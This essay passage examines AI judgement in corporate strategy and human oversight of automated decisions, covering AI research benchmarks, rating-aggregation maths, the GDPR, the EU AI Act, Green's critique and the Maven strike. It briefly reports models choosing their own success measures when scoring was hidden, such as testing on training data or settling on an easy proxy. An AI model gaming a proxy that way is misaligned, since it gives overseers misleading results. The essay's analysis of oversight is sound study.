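The models produced nothing fundamentally new, however. Jaffe and Sherburn had another AI sort 540 of the models' solutions by originality, and none had a major component that was missing from the published literature. Most of the better ones combined known methods. The human experts' solutions didn't contain an invention either. Of these, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing one and 8% modified one. The tasks may not have needed inventions, so these results don't show whether people are better at making them.

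The models had two weaknesses that would matter more in strategy. The best human researchers first checked how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The models also depended on a clear measure of success, and directors seldom have anything like a score that arrives within minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The drop isn't statistically significant, and the experts had been able to see the scoring method, so we don't know how much their efficiency would have fallen without it.

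TasteVal does not test the choice of problem. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closer by having models pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The correct answer is the one that experienced researchers settled on, partly after discussion. Individual experts agree with it an estimated 77% of the time. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. The test has only 92 comparisons, and it would mark a model wrong even if the model's judgment were better than the researchers'. Still, the result suggests that AI was weaker at choosing research problems than at working on them, at least in mid-2026.

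### What can a person add to a panel of AI judges?

Suppose the insurer's directors have ten AI ratings of a plan to leave the flood plains. Each rating equals the plan's true value plus an error with a variance of 1, and the errors of any two ratings have a correlation ρ. The average of n such ratings has an error variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n.

With ten ratings and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. Averaging removes much of the noise, which would explain why the combined rankings that Doshi and colleagues studied were better than single ones. But even a million ratings would leave a variance of about 0.5, because averaging can't remove the errors that the ratings share.

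Now add one director whose rating is just as noisy as a single AI rating, but whose errors are unrelated to the AI's. The best average weights each source by the inverse of its variance. This gives her 0.55/1.55, or about 35% of the weight, and the error variance becomes

(0.55 × 1) / (0.55 + 1) = 0.35.

Adding the human rater reduces the error far more than adding any number of AI ratings could, even though she is no more accurate than a single AI rating.

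| Who rates the plan | Error variance |
|---|---|
| One AI rating, or the director alone | 1.00 |
| Ten AI ratings | 0.55 |
| Ten AI ratings and the director, all weighted equally | 0.46 |
| Ten AI ratings, with 35% of the weight on the director | 0.35 |
| The best weights, if her errors have a correlation of 0.3 with each AI rating | 0.48 |
| The best weights, if that correlation is 0.5 | 0.55 |

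The benefit depends on her errors being independent of the AI's. If they resemble the AI's errors as closely as the AI ratings resemble one another, her rating adds no more than an eleventh AI rating would. That could easily happen if she relies on the same market reports or sees the AI's rating before writing down her own.

The calculation also assumes that the ratings are unbiased. If every AI rating overvalues fashionable ideas by the same amount, averaging them does not reduce the bias. An unbiased director with 35% of the weight would reduce it by 35%, but she may share it if she reads the same business press.

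It also assumes that the company knows how noisy each source is. If the director's errors have a variance of 3 and the company gives her half the weight, the joint variance is (0.55 + 3)/4 = 0.89, much higher than the 0.55 for the AI ratings alone. Adding poor AI systems to good ones can also make the result worse. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.1 against the professionals, while the ten best scored −0.3. A board makes too few strategic decisions to learn the right weights from them, but it could ask directors and AI systems for dozens of short-term forecasts about the company's markets and compare their accuracy.

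A person adds less as the AI improves. If the ten AI ratings had a joint variance of 0.1, adding an independent director with a variance of 1 would reduce it only to 0.09. This may be why no pairing of a person with an LLM beat the best LLM in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*. Several people would help more than one. Four directors with independent errors, each with a variance of 1, would reduce the original variance of 0.55 to 0.17, if they rate the plan separately and don't just follow the chief executive.

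### Who sets the goals?

A plan has a value only in relation to a goal, but all these calculations assume that it has a true value, which the ratings estimate. Suppose a perfect forecast shows that leaving the flood plains would raise the insurer's profits by €12 million a year and leave 30,000 households without insurance. Staying would therefore cost the company €400 a year per household. The company cannot tell from the forecast whether it should pay that. A customer-owned company might well choose differently from one that answers to shareholders, without either making a factual mistake.

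Choosing goals and choosing means are harder to separate in practice. Directors who tell an AI to find the plan with the highest profit over five years have already decided that the sixth year doesn't matter, perhaps without noticing. If they give it only a vague goal, it has to find its own measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, the models did this in almost every run. Opus 4.5 mostly tested its work on part of its own training data, and the results often predicted the real score poorly. An AI that has to "strengthen the company's position" might similarly settle on market share because it is easy to measure. The directors should ask what measure the AI used before they look at the plans it recommends.

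AI can also help people think about their goals. For example, it could point out that the directors are unwilling to pay €400 a year to keep a household insured but spend €900 per household to keep rural offices open. The directors might then change their minds about one of these, or explain why the cases differ. AI can also identify people whose interests the directors had overlooked.

An AI might weigh those interests more fairly than directors whose bonuses depend on profits. If so, the directors have good reason to listen to it, and the owners have good reason to change the bonuses. But better judgement doesn't by itself give anyone the right to choose a company's goals. An outside consultant may understand the insurer better than its owners do, but they can still reject her advice about what the company is for. The same applies to AI, however good its forecasts become. This doesn't mean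 the directors should decide alone, since the 30,000 households would bear much of the burden and have no seat on the board.

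## Does requiring human approval make decisions safer, and who is responsible?

An insurer's owners have the right to choose its goals even if an AI would choose better ones. Many people want a person involved in smaller decisions too, such as refusing a claim or a loan, for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Lawmakers in Europe and elsewhere have responded by requiring human oversight of many automated decisions. But human approval reliably prevents mistakes only when the person can find the AI's errors and has the power to act on them.

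### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

A person has to be responsible for a decision, because software can't pay compensation or be penalised. If an insurer wrongly refuses a €9,000 claim, the claimant needs someone who can explain the refusal and correct it. But that person need not have approved the refusal. A manager who set the software to hold back every claim with a fraud probability above 0.3 can answer for all of those claims, probably better than a handler who clicked "approve" on one of them.

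People also need to be able to contest decisions about them. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, points out that people often get no notice of an automated decision and no real chance to inspect or challenge it. If an insurer refuses a claim because it mistook a burst pipe for a slow leak, the claimant needs to know the reason so she can send photographs of the pipe, and someone must have the authority to reverse the refusal. Appeals help only the people who make them. If an insurer wrongly refuses 100 claims and 20 of the claimants appeal, a reviewer who corrects 70% of those cases still leaves 86 people without their money.

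Some decisions also need legitimate authority. The law allows a judge to send someone to prison, but not a stranger, even one whose judgments are more accurate. If a court simply adopts a private company's risk scores, the company's choices about what counts as "high risk" become public policy without a vote.

Green adds that justice sometimes requires attention to circumstances that the people who wrote the rules didn't foresee, and that algorithms can't adapt to them because they follow predetermined rules. This described the risk scores he studied well, but an LLM can read a letter about unusual circumstances and take it into account. As AI improves, the arguments from responsibility and authority don't weaken in the same way.

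### When is a score a decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

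This wording lets organizations avoid the rule by having software do the work and an employee sign the result. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union partly closed this loophole. A lender had refused credit to a person known as OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise OQ would have had little protection, since SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender wouldn't have known how SCHUFA had reached the score.

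The duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the credit agency and not just on the lender, as the lawyer Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The court also treated Article 22 as a ban in principle, so people are protected without having to object first, according to the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

The same reasoning could apply to an insurer that buys fraud scores from another company. If handlers refuse nearly every claim with a high score, the score may legally count as the decision even though a handler signs each letter. The court gave no figure for how much reliance is too much. European and British data regulators warn in their guidance that a process may count as solely automated if people agree with the software too often, but frequent agreement may only mean that the people and the software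 are both usually right.

One can work out how much agreement to expect. If the software is right on 95% of yes-or-no cases, the handler would be right on 90% by herself, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%

of cases. Even if all the software's errors fell on cases that she also got wrong, they would agree on only 95%. A handler with that record who agrees with the software 99% of the time must be letting it change her answers.

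### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act goes further than the GDPR, because it sets out what a human overseer must be able to do. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including those used for hiring, credit scoring and medicine. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current text, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people assigned to oversee it must be in a position to:

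- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output in any particular case;
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the law requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but allows exceptions for policing and border control. The second check adds little if both people mistake the same resemblance for a match.

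None of this applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what they are used for, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

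The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance but not settling water-damage claims. Software that an insurer uses to settle those claims would therefore probably fall outside Article 14, though Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, criticise the law for concentrating on the companies that provide AI systems, even though an organisation's work design and the work setting also cause automation bias. For example, a provider can warn a worker that people tend to trust its software too much, but it can't stop her employer from giving her 200 files a day.

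### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green collected 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, and found three approaches.

| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made *solely* by software | 20 | A token human signature gets around the rule |
| Insist that people keep their *discretion* | 14 | People often override the software when it is right and follow it when it is wrong |
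| Require *meaningful* human input | 7 | Nobody defines "meaningful", and the usual remedies, such as explanations, don't reliably help |

Green first argues that most of the evidence shows people can't do what policies requiring human oversight ask of them. Police officers in London thought that matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were. American judges relied too little on algorithms, often overriding recommendations to release defendants before trial. In several places, they also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Organisations often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Green argues that finding those mistakes is harder than making the prediction oneself.

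His second argument is that oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable. If officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent human corrections, they should improve it or not use it, but a rule requiring human review lets them adopt it anyway. The Austrian employment service, for example, praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helped decide what support job seekers received, but when people criticised the algorithm, the service called it only a "second opinion".

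Green also finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court said that the score could inform a sentence but not determine it, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so it is useless if it never changes any. The rule is less contradictory than he suggests. A score could decide a close case without being the only basis for the sentence, just as a reference can decide between two job applicants. But the court's reason for upholding Loomis's sentence doesn't help us judge whether the score improves other sentences.

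Green proposes *institutional oversight*, in which an agency must justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would first check whether the use is unacceptable no matter how accurate the algorithm is, as he believes police facial recognition is. If not, it would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how well the algorithm has performed in open, rigorous tests. Green doesn't want governments to remove the human reviewers and let the software run alone.

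| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides all or most cases | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together would test the combination, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it. It would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green models this last step on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

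### How strong is the critique?

Green is right that nobody should assume oversight works, but the evidence since then is more mixed than his conclusion suggests. In the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, orthopaedists reading spinal X-rays were usually right when they overrode the AI, while radiologists reading knee scans were wrong more often than not. Green himself cites child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's erroneous scores. Some people can oversee some systems, and we can find out which by testing them, as Green proposes.

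His proposal also treats people and algorithms unequally. When the evidence is unclear, people keep deciding alone without having to show that they do it well. If staff wrongly refuse 20% of valid benefit claims and an imperfect algorithm would wrongly refuse 10%, a long delay in approving the algorithm leaves more families without money. An agency could avoid this by measuring the errors of its existing process alongside those of the new one.

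In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) ask how an auditor could check whether an organisation meets a legal requirement for human oversight. The easier method is a checklist, with which the auditor confirms that staff have been trained and told about automation bias, and that a stop button exists. But an organisation could meet every item while its staff miss most of the errors. The alternative is to have overseers monitor the system for a set period and measure whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when they should and override accurately.

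Such tests take money and expertise, which small companies may lack, and the results may not carry over from one workplace to another. An organisation might also have to repeat them whenever the AI or the staff change. Fairness is even harder to test, because people disagree about which outputs are unfair. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. Experimenting only in those cases could miss a workplace that passes the checklist but has poor oversight, so auditors should also test some of the organisations that pass.

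Green also argues that even perfect reviewers would lend legitimacy to a system whose purpose is unjust, an objection that no such test can answer. If a city shouldn't be tracking its residents' faces, correcting the false matches doesn't make the tracking acceptable. People who review individual matches have no authority to decide whether the city should track faces, so that decision belongs with the city's voters and their representatives.

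### Who gets the blame?

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who had limited control over what happened. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator takes the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and its builders. An Observer column, also titled *Moral crumple zones*, cites the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France jet and the safety driver of an Uber self-driving car. After the Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the driver but not the company.

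Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined a detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Because the chief and the companies chose to put the system into use, Green holds them more responsible than the officers.

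Operators can still be at fault. The Uber driver had been streaming a television show on her phone, and the Detroit officers could have investigated before making an arrest. Green accepts this, but says that how much we blame operators should depend on whether the organisation should have been using the system, and whether anyone could reasonably have expected them to catch its errors.

The same test applies to an insurer. A claims handler who has an hour to read a file and ignores the plumber's invoice is responsible for the mistake. If she has 2.4 minutes per file and sees only a summary that leaves the invoice out, the manager who arranged her work that way bears most of the responsibility. The SCHUFA ruling similarly moves legal duties from the employee who signs the letter towards the company that produces the score.

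### The Maven targeting system

The US military uses Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, to help select targets. It used Maven in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. On the first day, two American missiles struck a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*.

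That headline overstates what is known. Erfan relays a Bloomberg investigation citing officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. The officials reportedly found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI all contributed to the strike. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

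The official findings remain secret. The investigation began in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, and members of Congress demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed another Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would publish nothing before the 3 November elections. The Pentagon had still published nothing by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

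Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, as The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* But a human decision is a safeguard only if the person making it could have discovered that the target was a school. If the file and the images were both out of date, she could have studied them carefully and still missed the error.

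Newsweek also reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is an average of about one every 86 seconds, but we can't tell from this rate how long anyone spent on each target, because many teams may have worked at once and some may have prepared their targets months earlier. To judge whether human approval was a meaningful check, the public would need to know how much time the reviewers had, which sources they could check and how often they rejected a target.

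Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven has reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A rise in deaths doesn't prove that the AI caused it, since an army may also be striking more targets or fighting in more crowded places. Only the military could make a fair comparison, which would need the share of strikes that hit the wrong target with and without Maven, for similar kinds of target.

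If the press reports are right, whoever approved the strike shares responsibility with those who failed to keep the target data current, those who cut the staff meant to protect civilians, and the commanders who decided how far to rely on the software.

### What real oversight needs

A reviewer needs enough time to reach her own judgement. An organisation can find out how much by timing people who do the same work without AI. If a claims handler has time to examine only a fifth of her claims properly, her employer should either give her more time or have her examine only that fifth and admit that the software decides the rest.

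She also needs *information* that doesn't come from the AI, such as the original invoice and photographs, and sometimes a way to ask the claimant questions. Someone reviewing a military target might need a recent image from a separate source.

Reviewers need the *power to refuse* in practice as well as on paper. If approval takes one click but a refusal takes a written explanation and a supervisor's signature, a busy reviewer will tend to approve. Green proposes testing such requirements because they might prevent careless overrides. An employer could reduce the imbalance by also asking for written reasons for a random sample of approvals. It should also check whether reviewers who frequently refuse miss their targets or lose their bonuses.

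Finally, the organisation has to measure how often people override correctly, not just how often they override. In this example, the AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong ones (30) but also rejects 6% of the right ones (57).

| | AI was wrong | AI was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer overrides | 30 | 57 | 87 |
| Reviewer accepts | 20 | 893 | 913 |
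| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

About two thirds of the reviewer's 87 overrides were mistakes, and errors rose from 50 to 77. An auditor who knew only the number of overrides might think that the oversight was working well. Whether the decisions became less safe depends on the kinds of error. If the 30 errors the reviewer corrected were wrongful refusals and the 57 she introduced were small overpayments, the claimants may still be better off.

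To get these figures, an organisation can plant deliberately wrong recommendations among the ordinary ones, without telling the reviewer which they are, and stop them before they take effect. It also needs to recheck a sample of ordinary cases to see how often she rejects correct advice. If she catches 60 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for her true detection rate runs from about 50% to 69%, and a test with only ten would give a much wider interval. The planted errors should resemble the AI's real ones, including rare and serious ones, because a reviewer who spots a wrong total may not notice that an invoice is missing.
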